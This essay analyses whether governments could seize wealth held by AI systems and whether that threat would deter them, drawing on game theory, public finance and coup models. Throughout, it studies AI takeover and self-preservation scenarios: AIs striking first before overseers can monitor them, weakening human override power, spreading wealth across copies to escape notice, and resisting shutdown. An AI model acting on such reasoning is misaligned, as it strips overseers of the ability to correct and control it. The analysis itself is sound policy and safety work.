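Salib and Goldstein use game theory to ask when humans and AIs would leave each other alone. They treat humans as one player and AIs as another, and the two meet once. Each can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. An AI attack means permanently depriving humans of power. Only the order of the payoffs matters.

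| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If the AIs ignore humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Humans therefore do better by attacking in either case, and so do the AIs. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each 3,000.

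Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could change this. If AIs could make enforceable contracts, humans might supply computing power in exchange for a vaccine, and each side would gain 3. A party that broke the contract would have to pay damages and get only 2. An attack ends the game, but trade can go on indefinitely, and after 1,667 exchanges each side would have gained more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Peace then becomes stable, though war remains stable too, because a player who expects an attack still does better by attacking.

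### Whether past trade protects a fortune

The number of past rounds of trade does not protect wealth from confiscation. The online commenter who thought that about 1,661 rounds would make confiscation self-defeating was recalling this game, for which the correct number is 1,667. Relying on past rounds for protection is a more serious mistake than getting the number wrong.

In the game, an attacker's total payoff is 5,000 no matter when the attack comes, as if the attack wiped out all earlier gains from trade. A legislature that confiscated a fortune would keep the vaccines and income its citizens had already received, so it would only have to weigh the fortune, which may be growing, against future trade.

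Suppose that trade brings humans and an AI the same gain every year, that the AI saves all of its share at a return of 5 per cent, and that humans discount future income at 5 per cent. Humans then always value future trade at 20 times their yearly gain. The AI's fortune passes that value after about 14 years, or after about seven and a half if its savings earn 30 per cent. On these assumptions, the temptation to confiscate grows the longer the two sides trade.

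Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, which values later gains less than earlier ones. They say that including it would generally only mean that peace required more rounds. But if each round is worth 0.06 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of gains of 3 is worth only 5,000 in total, and with any heavier discount trade can never match a successful attack. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, the two sides would have to trade about every four days to keep the discount per round that low.

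The conclusion may still be right for another reason. An AI that invested its savings in laboratories and factories would have more to sell, so humans' gains from trade could grow as fast as its fortune. Confiscation might then never be worthwhile. Seizure would also be less attractive if it destroyed much of the wealth it took. In both cases the fortune is safe because of what it will produce, so an AI that hoarded its money would be at greater risk of confiscation than one that built things people wanted.

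Confiscation need not lead to war. Salib and Goldstein consider a law that protects AIs from deletion but lets humans keep most of what the AIs produce. In their model, humans get a payoff of 3,500 by exploiting the AIs and 3,000 by leaving them alone, while the AIs get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, so the humans exploit the AIs and the AIs obey. A government that took an AI's savings but left it running would be doing something similar.

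But this arrangement is fragile. The AIs must get more than 1,000 or they will fight, and the humans must get more than 3,000 or they will prefer to leave the AIs alone, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. The amount to share is the value of a successful attack, which is 5,000 in the example. If it were only 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides.

Trade restrains each side only while the other has something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs might hire humans even after surpassing them at everything. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour still saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do it. Likewise, an AI short of chips might leave server maintenance to people. If it were short of energy, though, it would have a reason to get rid of humans, who need energy to live. In either case, humans would still need the AIs' work.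 Trade should therefore restrain human governments for longer than it restrains AIs, making confiscation less likely when an AI is most useful.

### Alaska with the roles reversed

Assadi uses Alaska to argue that AIs would leave human property alone because taking from one group unsettles every other owner. This argument doesn't require humans and AIs to trade with each other. Assadi also points to Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and abolished private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin gave up the policy.

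Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief because he takes eggs from a hen. Similarly, AIs could respect one another's property and still take everything from humans. AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds to check that none of them planned to steal from the others, and humans couldn't take part in such a deal. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and require people to obey the mice's decisions. They predict that people would soon hold nearly all the power, regardless of the law.

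Both arguments concern AIs taking from humans. In the reverse case, the example of the hen's eggs suggests that a government could seize AI-held wealth without alarming human owners. Assadi discusses a precedent for this, though for a different purpose. In the 1830s the United States took the lands of the Cherokees and other tribes with which it had made treaties. Assadi argues that this gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers and made the wars against them worse. But white settlers went on buying and improving land, because confidence fell only among people who resembled the victims. By analogy, a seizure of AI-held wealth would frighten other AIs much more than it would frighten human homeowners.

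Human investors, however, would have to guess whether a legislature would stop at AIs, which would be hard because AI-held wealth currently sits inside ordinary companies. If the government took over a software firm because an AI made most of its decisions, the owners of any firm that relied heavily on AI would wonder whether it would take theirs too. Assadi's argument therefore has some force when the government seizes wealth from companies. If AIs had property rights and owned wealth separately, the government could single that wealth out more easily, and the argument would have much less force.

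As the city of mice illustrates, a law that gives wealth to a powerless group is unstable, so humans could probably take back an AI's wealth while the AI was weak. But if AIs became much more capable than people, a law that let humans take their wealth would be unstable for the same reason, which is a problem for the reversibility reply.

### Promises that an AI could believe

Some AI safety researchers want to pay AIs for cooperation. A company might offer an AI money or computing time for admitting to goals its makers hadn't intended, or for revealing how other copies of itself had sabotaged research. The offer works only if the AI expects to keep the payment. Even if the company opens a bank account and gives the AI the password, the company or a court can take the money back until the AI spends it.

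Researchers who study these deals doubt that the public would defend an AI's property. Many people don't believe that AIs have interests that matter. Few would worry that their own property might be taken next, since the line between humans and AIs is an obvious place for a government to stop. Most people also don't expect to lose much if trade with AIs breaks down.

An AI that understood this would heavily discount any offer. In one advocate's illustration, humans sincerely promise an AI half of all future resources. If there is an even chance that they will keep the promise, and the AI halves the value again because it can't be sure its evidence is real, the offer is worth an eighth of those resources to it. Advocates therefore look for payments that nobody can take back, such as computing time that the AI uses at once. For larger promises, they suggest foundations with a duty to pay and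 public commitments by companies not to lie to their AIs.

These researchers see the state's power to take wealth back as a defect, but the reversibility reply depends on that power. A government could try to meet both concerns by guaranteeing small payments and keeping its power over large fortunes. The AI would then have to trust the government not to lower the limit on what is guaranteed, which later legislatures could always do.

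### Acting in time

Even if governments were willing to take a threatening fortune, they would have to notice the threat while they could still act. If AI-run firms owned 1 per cent of all wealth and grew by 30 per cent a year, while everyone else's wealth grew by 5 per cent, the firms would own a tenth of all wealth after about 11 years and half about ten years later. A determined legislature can act much faster than that. Hungary's Parliament re-enacted its severance tax within three weeks of losing in court, and even West Germany's levy took only four years.

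Deciding when to begin is harder. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to unite quickly against AIs after something frightening, such as a failed attempt to seize power, and think that the AIs' legal rights would do little to stop them. Lawful accumulation may never produce such an event, because the firms own somewhat more each year and their products probably improve. Salib and Goldstein admit that an early grant of rights could become a "point of no return", because AIs would by then be part of everyday life.

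One proposal would make an AI's rights conditional on how it uses its money. The law would stop recognizing the AI's contracts and property claims if it used its wealth to increase its ability to harm humans. The penalty would depend on how useful the violation was to an AI seeking to escape control, since the violation might do no immediate harm. This rule would let a government act before a disaster, and it would worry other owners less than seizing wealth based on its size alone. But someone would have to spot the violation, and a court might struggle to decide whether a lawful donation to a political campaign counted as a violation.

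Human co-owners would also resist. In the billion-dollar example, the holder lost $745 million and the state gained $574 million. If human shareholders owned more than 77 per cent of the company, fully compensating them would cost the state more than it gained from the seizure. The state could refuse to compensate them, but they would vote against it and sue, and their pension funds would probably object. A government that only wanted to reduce an AI's power might accept the loss, but it would have to explain to taxpayers why they were paying for it. Rich owners can also change the law before anyone threatens them, as California's billionaires did with Proposition 42.

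### When the budget depends on AI

The cost of a seizure would rise as governments came to rely on AI-run firms for revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe how that reliance could develop. Rich countries now rely mainly on taxes on wages. If machines replaced most workers, governments could tax what people consume instead. But AIs might eventually own most of the capital and spend the returns on their own projects, which a tax on human consumption wouldn't reach. Governments would then have to tax the AIs' capital directly.

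Korinek and Lockwood treat this last stage as a harvesting problem. In their model, one AI owns all the capital. Each year it spends part of its resources on its own goals, the government takes a share τ of the rest for people to live on, and the AI reinvests what remains. A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later. Under the simplest assumptions about what people want, the best rate is

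τ = 1 − β,

where β measures how much people value next year's well-being compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, the best rate is 4 per cent, however productive the AI is.

That tax would not stop the AI from getting richer. In one of Korinek and Lockwood's numerical examples, the AI's capital grows by 20 per cent a year before tax. With a 4 per cent tax, it would still grow by about 15 per cent a year and double roughly every five years. When they assume that people care more about keeping their consumption steady over time, the best rate rises to about 11 per cent, and the capital still grows by about 7 per cent a year. Only a tax of nearly 17 per cent would stop the growth. A government that chose the tax rate purely for its citizens' long-term benefit would therefore let the AI's fortune grow, unless it also worried about the AI's power, which the model leaves out.

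The model also assumes that the AI stays in charge of the capital. A government that could seize the capital and manage it equally well would gain whatever the AI had been spending on itself. Korinek and Lockwood consider a surprise levy on existing capital, which in theory would do less economic damage than a yearly tax. They judge it impractical because of concerns about expropriation and because governments can't bind themselves in advance. They favour having governments buy shares early through a sovereign wealth fund, or get companies to promise part of any exceptional profits.

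If a seizure halved the output of AI-run firms and the tax they paid for a year, a government that got 5 per cent of its revenue from them would lose 2.5 per cent of its revenue, and one that got 80 per cent from them would lose 40 per cent. Such dependence doesn't always prevent a seizure, though. Saudi Arabia relied heavily on oil when it bought out Aramco's owners, and it did well because the engineers stayed. A state that took over AI-run firms would likewise need the AIs to keep working for it.

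*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of sharing the income from an economy with AGI, meaning AI, including robots, that could do nearly all human work. It ranks the options by how much control citizens get over the capital itself. A basic income paid in cash gives them very little control, because they can only vote for the politicians who tax and regulate the firms. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, with a right to dividends even if a firm moves abroad. Under "universal basic capital", citizens own shares directly.

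Those who favour the last two options worry that the rich, or the state, might stop supporting people whose work had become worthless. The threat of strikes may partly explain why democracy and welfare spending grew after the Industrial Revolution. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, since every rich country supports many people who don't work, especially the elderly. But most adults in those countries still work and pay taxes, so these transfers are weak evidence about an economy where hardly anyone does.

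Public shareholding would give every citizen a reason to oppose a seizure that damaged the firms, because it would threaten their dividends. Shareholders can also replace a company's managers or stop it from buying political influence, without the government having to confiscate anything. Voting shares would be much more useful for this than cash payments.

*Dos Capital* forecasts that if voters keep control and inequality becomes extreme, the largest fortunes will be heavily taxed or confiscated outright. If voters lose control, it forecasts that whoever has taken over will decide, and that this would probably be the AIs. On this view, governments would be willing to act but might lose the ability to do so first.

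The most drastic option Trammell and Ho describe is meant to prevent that loss. The state would give each citizen some valuable equipment with a switch that could shut it down or even destroy it. Citizens could then stop production, much as workers do in a strike, without waiting for a court or legislature. Trammell and Ho acknowledge the immense risks of building such switches into critical infrastructure. The government would also have to install the switches while it still had the power to require them, when most voters might see no need for them.

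## Whether the risk of seizure rescues the cost argument

The cost argument concerns what an AI decides to do before any seizure. Even if a government could take the AI's fortune, would want to, and would act in time, the argument holds only if the AI would foresee the seizure and the prospect of it would make lawful accumulation not worthwhile.

### What an AI would foresee

An AI able to build a fortune could presumably learn from the history of expropriation that takings are uncommon in any one year. *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1982) cites an estimate that developing countries took about 20 per cent of the value of foreign investment without compensation between 1956 and 1972. If all of that investment had been in place for the whole 17 years, the risk of seizure would have been about 1.3 per cent a year. Much of it arrived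 later, so the true figure was higher, perhaps 2 or 3 per cent.

But those investors had already adjusted to the danger. In Eaton and Gersovitz's model, a host country weighs the capital it would gain against the loss of the foreign managers who would leave with the owners. Investors know this and keep their investment just below the level at which the country would gain from expropriation. With perfect foresight on both sides, no expropriation would happen, yet the threat would still keep investment down. A low rate of seizure may therefore mean that the threat is limiting investment. An AI that grew past the size that cautious investors choose should expect a hazard above 2 or 3 per cent.

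It is less obvious that an AI would calculate this way at all. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider the possibility that training produces a bundle of competing habits instead of an AI that consistently pursues goals. Such an AI might keep saving because training had rewarded saving, whatever the legislature was likely to do. They answer that any system that counts as AGI would be able to plan, and so would recognize that power is useful. The same ability would let it recognize the risk of losing what it had gained. Foresight is therefore a reasonable assumption for the most capable AIs, but the probability of seizure they foresee may be small.

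### A smaller gain and a real cost

The reversibility reply does not distinguish between a seizure that reduces what the AI expects to gain and one that leaves the AI worse off than if it had never tried.

Let an asset pay y a year, let r be the rate at which the owner discounts future income, and let h be a constant seizure hazard. On average, the asset is worth

y / (r + h).

If y is 5 and r is 5 per cent, the asset is worth 100 with no risk of seizure, about 71 at a hazard of 2 per cent, and 20 at a hazard of 20 per cent. If each seizure takes only three-quarters of the holding, roughly the share in the billion-dollar example, the value at a 20 per cent hazard rises from 20 to 25. All of these values are positive, so an AI that could get the asset for nothing should accept it, however likely the government is to seize it later.

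Now add an entry cost, c, which covers whatever the AI gives up to acquire the asset, and a penalty, D, which it suffers on top of losing the asset. Shutdown would be such a penalty. Accumulation pays when

(y − hD) / (r + h) > c.

The table applies this to an entry cost of 10.

| Hazard per year | Penalty on seizure | Value before entry cost | Worth accumulating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | Yes |
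| 2% | 0 | 71 | Yes |
| 20% | 0 | 20 | Yes |
| 2% | 250 | 0 | No |
| 20% | 250 | −180 | No |

Without a penalty, the hazard would have to exceed 45 per cent a year to deter the AI. At a hazard of 2 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 215, or 43 years of income from the asset. At 20 per cent, a penalty above 12.5 is enough.

These results depend on the low entry cost. If c were 90, a hazard of 0.6 per cent would be enough without any penalty. Ordinary investors are closer to that position because they pay nearly the full value of what they buy, so a modest risk of expropriation can keep them out of a country. An AI that gets rich by working starts with little capital to lose, and its labour may also cost it very little, especially if it can run many copies of itself.

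Even people who invest their own effort may respond only a little to the risk of seizure. In *Hazards of Expropriation*, Jacoby, Li and Rozelle (2002) estimated the risk that farmers in northeast China would lose individual plots when their villages reallocated land. The farmers kept farming, but they put less organic fertilizer, which improves the soil for years, on the plots they were more likely to lose. Even so, Jacoby and colleagues calculated that secure tenure would bring only minimal gains in efficiency.

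Carlsmith's inequality gives the same result. The AI that could get 98 out of 100 peacefully needed a 98 per cent chance of success before it bid for power. Failure is much milder if the government only takes the money. Suppose the AI then ends up with 97.9, which is its original 98 less 0.1 for wasted effort. It should try to get rich if it has more than about a 5 per cent chance of keeping the gains.

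A penalty deters accumulation only if the AI can avoid it by staying poor. Companies retire old models whether or not those models have earned anything. Suppose an AI with no property has a 1 per cent chance each year of a shutdown, which carries a penalty of 250. Its expected loss is about 42. If getting rich raises the chance to 2 per cent, the income from its asset exactly offsets the expected penalty, leaving it at 0. Accumulating therefore makes the AI about 42 better off, which easily covers an entry cost of 10.

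Ordinary confiscation therefore gives the cost argument little support. Punishing owners for having grown rich would support it more, but legal systems seldom punish lawful owners for that, at least openly. Khodorkovsky lost both Yukos and his freedom, but Russian prosecutors had to accuse him of crimes first.

### How long the AI needs the money

If holdings are seized at a constant rate of h per year, the chance that a holding is still untaken after T years is e^(−hT). How much this matters depends on what the AI wants the money for.

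An AI that needs a sum of money for five years to finish a scientific project has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it long enough if the hazard of seizure is 2 per cent a year. Even at 20 per cent a year, it has a 37 per cent chance, and a half-finished project may be worth something.

An AI that wants influence for a century is in a much worse position. At a hazard of 2 per cent a year, only about 13.5 per cent of holdings survive that long. Dividing its wealth among ten holders would give it a 77 per cent chance that at least one survived, if the risks were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a government that turned against AI-held wealth would go after all ten. The hazard would deter this AI less if it cared only about the average size of its fortune. Money that survived a century at 5 per cent a year would have grown about 130-fold, so the average over all cases, including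 total losses, would still be almost 18 times the original sum.

A third AI spends its income as it arrives. If it never holds more than a month's income and can go on working after a seizure, a hazard of 20 per cent costs it less than 2 per cent of its income on average. Insecurity encourages this kind of spending, as it encouraged Venezuela's oil companies to pump faster. An AI that responded in the same way would turn its savings into things much harder for a government to take back.

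Only the AI with the five-year project clearly has modest goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung contrast a closed-ended goal, such as having fun tonight, with an open-ended one, such as maximizing pleasure, which has no limit in time or space. The AI that wants a century of influence has at least a very long horizon, but its goal may still need few resources, such as keeping one small museum open for a hundred years. The AI that spends as it earns would have a modest goal if it bought the same amount of computing time every month, but not if it bought as many paperclips as possible.

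The risk of confiscation matters most to an AI that wants lasting influence, but the cost argument is about AIs with modest goals. An AI that needs a limited sum for a limited time has little reason to worry about confiscation, which weakens the reversibility reply.

The time it takes to get rich, rather than the risk of taxation or seizure, may hold a modest AI back. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) imagine a great mathematician who wants to spend her life proving theorems. She needs money for food and shelter, and would cross the street for an extra $10 million, but she might well refuse to spend years getting rich. Getting rich might take much less effort for an AI that can assign a copy of itself to the stock market.

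Modest agents may also want more than they need for their main purpose. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that an "easy to please" agent, one that finds most outcomes nearly perfect, will especially want the power to protect itself against the few that are terrible. Savings would serve as insurance. The reversibility reply has some force here, because savings are poor insurance against a government that can take them on the day it orders the shutdown. They would still be useful against a rival AI or the bankruptcy of the company that ran the servers.

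### When the hazard depends on size

A constant hazard of seizure is a simplification. Governments may ignore small fortunes and seize medium-sized ones, while the owners of very large fortunes may be able to defend theirs. The hazards in this table are invented to show the effect of such a pattern. Each fortune earns 5 per cent a year, and its owner discounts at the same rate.

| Fortune | Hazard per year | Value to the owner |
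|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.1% | $98 million |
| $10 billion | 20% | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion | 1% | $833 billion |

If the government ignored fortunes of $2.5 billion, the owner of the $10 billion would be better off with that amount. An AI with limited needs would stop at $2.5 billion. This helps the reversibility reply, since a risk of seizure that begins at a certain size gives such an AI a reason to stay below it, which a risk that is the same at every size doesn't.

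A more ambitious AI would have to grow its fortune through the dangerous range. If that range runs from $1 billion to $100 billion and the fortune grows by 30 per cent a year, this takes about 17 and a half years. At a hazard of 20 per cent, the AI has a 3 per cent chance of getting through. If the fortune doubles every year, it takes less than seven years and the chance rises to 26 per cent. The pattern therefore favours fast growth. Even the slower AI may find the attempt worthwhile if it values money strictly in proportion to its amount, because a 3 per cent chance of multiplying a fortune by 100 triples its expected size, before any discount for the wait.

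AIs could also avoid the dangerous range by spreading wealth among many of them. A thousand AIs with $10 million each would own $10 billion between them, and none would attract much attention. If they were copies of one model with the same goals, the government would be overlooking what was in effect a single large fortune.

It is uncertain whether very large fortunes are safer from seizure. California's billionaires defeated a tax on their wealth, but Yukos lost its assets despite its size. Size seems to protect owners only if they also have something the government needs or fears. In Eaton and Gersovitz's model, investors can make their property less tempting to take by choosing a different technology, such as one that relies more on managers who would leave after a seizure. An AI could do something similar by building firms that nobody else knew how to run. If it succeeded, the threat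 of seizure would be weakest against the largest fortunes, which matter most to the reply.

### Insecurity as a reason to seek power

A threat to an AI's wealth also gives the AI more reason to remove that threat. In Carlsmith's inequality, the threat lowers the value of behaving peacefully. Suppose a policy meant to discourage lawful accumulation made the AI fear losing everything, and that this fear reduced that value from 98 to 60, while a successful bid for power was still worth 100 and a failed one 0. The AI would then favour a bid for power if its chance of success exceeded 60 per cent, rather than 98 per cent.

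*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes a more general version of this point. A standing human power to override an AI lowers what the AI can expect to achieve, whatever its goal, unless it expects to benefit from correction. The AI therefore has some reason to weaken that power. Whether it tries depends on how demanding that would be, and Clark accepts that simple compliance may turn out to be the least demanding option. An AI might also make itself indispensable, or try to influence the people who hold the power.

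Economists have studied the same motive in human elites. In a model by Acemoglu and Robinson (1999), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, poorer voters in a democracy tax the rich, and from time to time the rich have a chance to mount a coup. They take it if the coup costs less than the future taxes it would save them. For each member of the elite, with the voters taxing as they please, the condition is

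K < βT(1 − q) / [1 − β(1 − q)].

K is the cost of the coup, T is what the member loses to redistribution each year, β is today's value of one dollar next year, and q is the yearly chance that unrest will later force the elite to give the vote back. If T is 10, β is 0.95 and q is 0.1, the member gains from a coup whenever it costs less than about 59.

Voters can respond by cutting taxes while the danger lasts. If a coup is possible in one year out of five, this works as long as the coup would cost more than about 46. The threat alone then holds taxes down, and the rich never have to act. Below 46, the rich stage a coup even if voters abolish the tax that year, because they know taxes will rise again once the opportunity has passed and voters can't credibly promise otherwise. Acemoglu and Robinson add that even the expectation of radical reform can make a coup more likely, citing Guatemala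 in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973.

The same reasoning applies to an AI that has a temporary chance to protect itself, perhaps because its overseers haven't yet learned how to monitor it. If it expects confiscation later and doesn't believe assurances now, waiting means losing the chance. It therefore has a reason to strike first, even if it would have been content with what it had.

AIs, however, would be closer to the merchants and industrialists of the nineteenth century, who were growing rich without political rights, than to an old ruling class. Ansell and Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratisation* that such groups drove the spread of democracy because they wanted protection from the state. In their model, a rising group rebels when its chance of winning, multiplied by what it would gain from protection, exceeds the cost of fighting. Growing wealth raises both the chance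 and the gain. Suppose that the group earns 100 a year, stands to lose 30 of it to a predatory government, and has a 20 per cent chance of winning. Rebellion is then worth 6, which doesn't justify a cost of 10. If the group's income doubles, so that it stands to lose 60, and its chance of winning rises to 35 per cent, rebellion is worth 21. The landed elite may foresee this and share power without a fight.

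Ansell and Samuels disagree with Acemoglu and Robinson about who fears whom, but both theories treat fear for one's property as a reason to seek power. Companies provide direct evidence of this motive. Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, studied firms that had lost property in Iran, Guatemala, the Congo, Cuba and Chile, where the United States or its allies then secretly planned to overthrow the government. The share price of a company that had lost all its assets to nationalization rose by about 9 per cent in the four days after officials secretly authorized a coup, so somebody was trading on leaks. The total gains from these authorizations were about three times the gains from the coups themselves.

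Dube and colleagues conclude that the companies had a strong financial incentive to lobby for coups, since successful ones led to the return of their property. In Iran, however, only part of the property was returned, and share prices can't show that the lobbying had any effect. But the telephone company ITT did offer the CIA $1 million to overthrow Chile's president, Salvador Allende.

This response may not always occur. In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman find that more equal societies tend to be more democratic, but that the link between inequality and changes of regime, in either direction, is much less robust. Russia's magnates mostly did not resist as Putin took one company after another. Acemoglu and Robinson assume away the difficulty of organizing a coup, which is central to Guriev and Sonin's account. AIs might find it easier to act together than oligarchs do,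 particularly if they were copies of one another, but governments could have them monitor each other.

### Holding less, and having something to lose

If an AI with modest goals fears seizure, it would do better to own less than to rebel. Eaton and Gersovitz's investors do the same when they keep their holdings below the size that would tempt the host government. An AI that needs $50 million and believes that the government ignores anything below $1 billion has no reason to attempt a coup. But it has to know roughly how much it can own before it risks seizure, so a government that wants AIs to hold less should probably announce a limit and keep to it.

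Holding fewer resources doesn't help an AI that fears for its existence. Levinstein and Rushing think that an AI might take more aggressive measures if it saw humans as a genuine threat to its survival, even if its goals gave it little reason to want resources. This complicates deterrence. At a hazard of 2 per cent, only a penalty as severe as shutdown outweighed the gains from accumulation, but fear of shutdown is also one of the best reasons for an AI to resist.

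The two can be reconciled if the AI is safe as long as it stays within the limit. Suppose the law reliably protects an AI's operation and a small amount of property, and this gives it 95 of the 100 it could want. A bid for power again needs a 95 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile. The government can then attach a heavy penalty to growing beyond the limit, because an AI can avoid the penalty by complying. Tarsney uses decision theory to reach the compatible result that near-absolute power will tempt most agents that have a good chance of getting it, unless their peaceful prospects are already very good or seeking power has very large downsides. Secure limited rights improve those peaceful prospects, which a general threat to take everything would worsen.

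The obstacle is again the commitment problem, which already makes promises to AIs hard to believe. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite faces the same problem in reverse before democracy arrives. The poor don't trust a promise of future redistribution, so the elite has to give them the vote, which lets them enforce it. Giving AIs votes might make their rights credible, but it would do so by giving them a say over whether humans could ever take their wealth back, so the protection would no longer be fully reversible.

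Weaker commitments may be enough for an AI that wants little. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that land reform and education can stabilize a democracy because they are hard to reverse and reduce later demands for redistribution. A small endowment that a later legislature couldn't easily recover might do the same for AIs. Some evidence suggests that secure owners can be content with a system they don't control. Ansell and Samuels argue in *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy* (2018) that economic elites often leave democratic institutions alone because those institutions serve their interests. But those elites had votes, lawyers and a hand in designing the rules, so an AI with only a statutory allowance would have less reason to feel secure.

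### Deterring an AI and correcting the outcome

People who fear AI wealth may not care whether the threat of seizure deters anyone, so long as humans can take the wealth back when they need to. Human safety depends more on the chance that a seizure will succeed once a fortune has become dangerous than on h, the yearly chance that the government will take the AI's property, which affects the AI's decision.

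A restrained government might take lawful fortunes so rarely that h was 0.1 per cent. An asset worth 100 without that risk would still be worth 98, so the threat would deter almost nobody. But if 95 per cent of the government's attempts against dangerous fortunes succeeded, its citizens would be fairly well protected. A greedy government that seized a fifth of all fortunes each year, regardless of danger, would leave the same asset worth 20. That is still more than an entry cost of 10, so the AIs would not be deterred. After five years, 37 per cent of the dangerous fortunes would remain untouched, so the government would not have reliably corrected the outcome either, and it would have given all the AIs a reason to seek protection.

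Deterrence can also make a government overestimate its power to correct. Suppose nine in ten AIs would keep their wealth in banks, where 95 per cent of seizures succeed, and the tenth would hold it in forms where only 30 per cent succeed. The average success rate is 88.5 per cent. If the threat of seizure deters only the AIs that would have used banks, far fewer AIs will accumulate fortunes, but only 30 per cent of seizures from the remaining ones will succeed.

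Seizure may also come too late, since the AI with the five-year project could have finished before anyone decides to act. There may be nothing to correct if it was building a telescope, but if it was paying for a campaign to change the law on AI property, the government can take only the money that is left.
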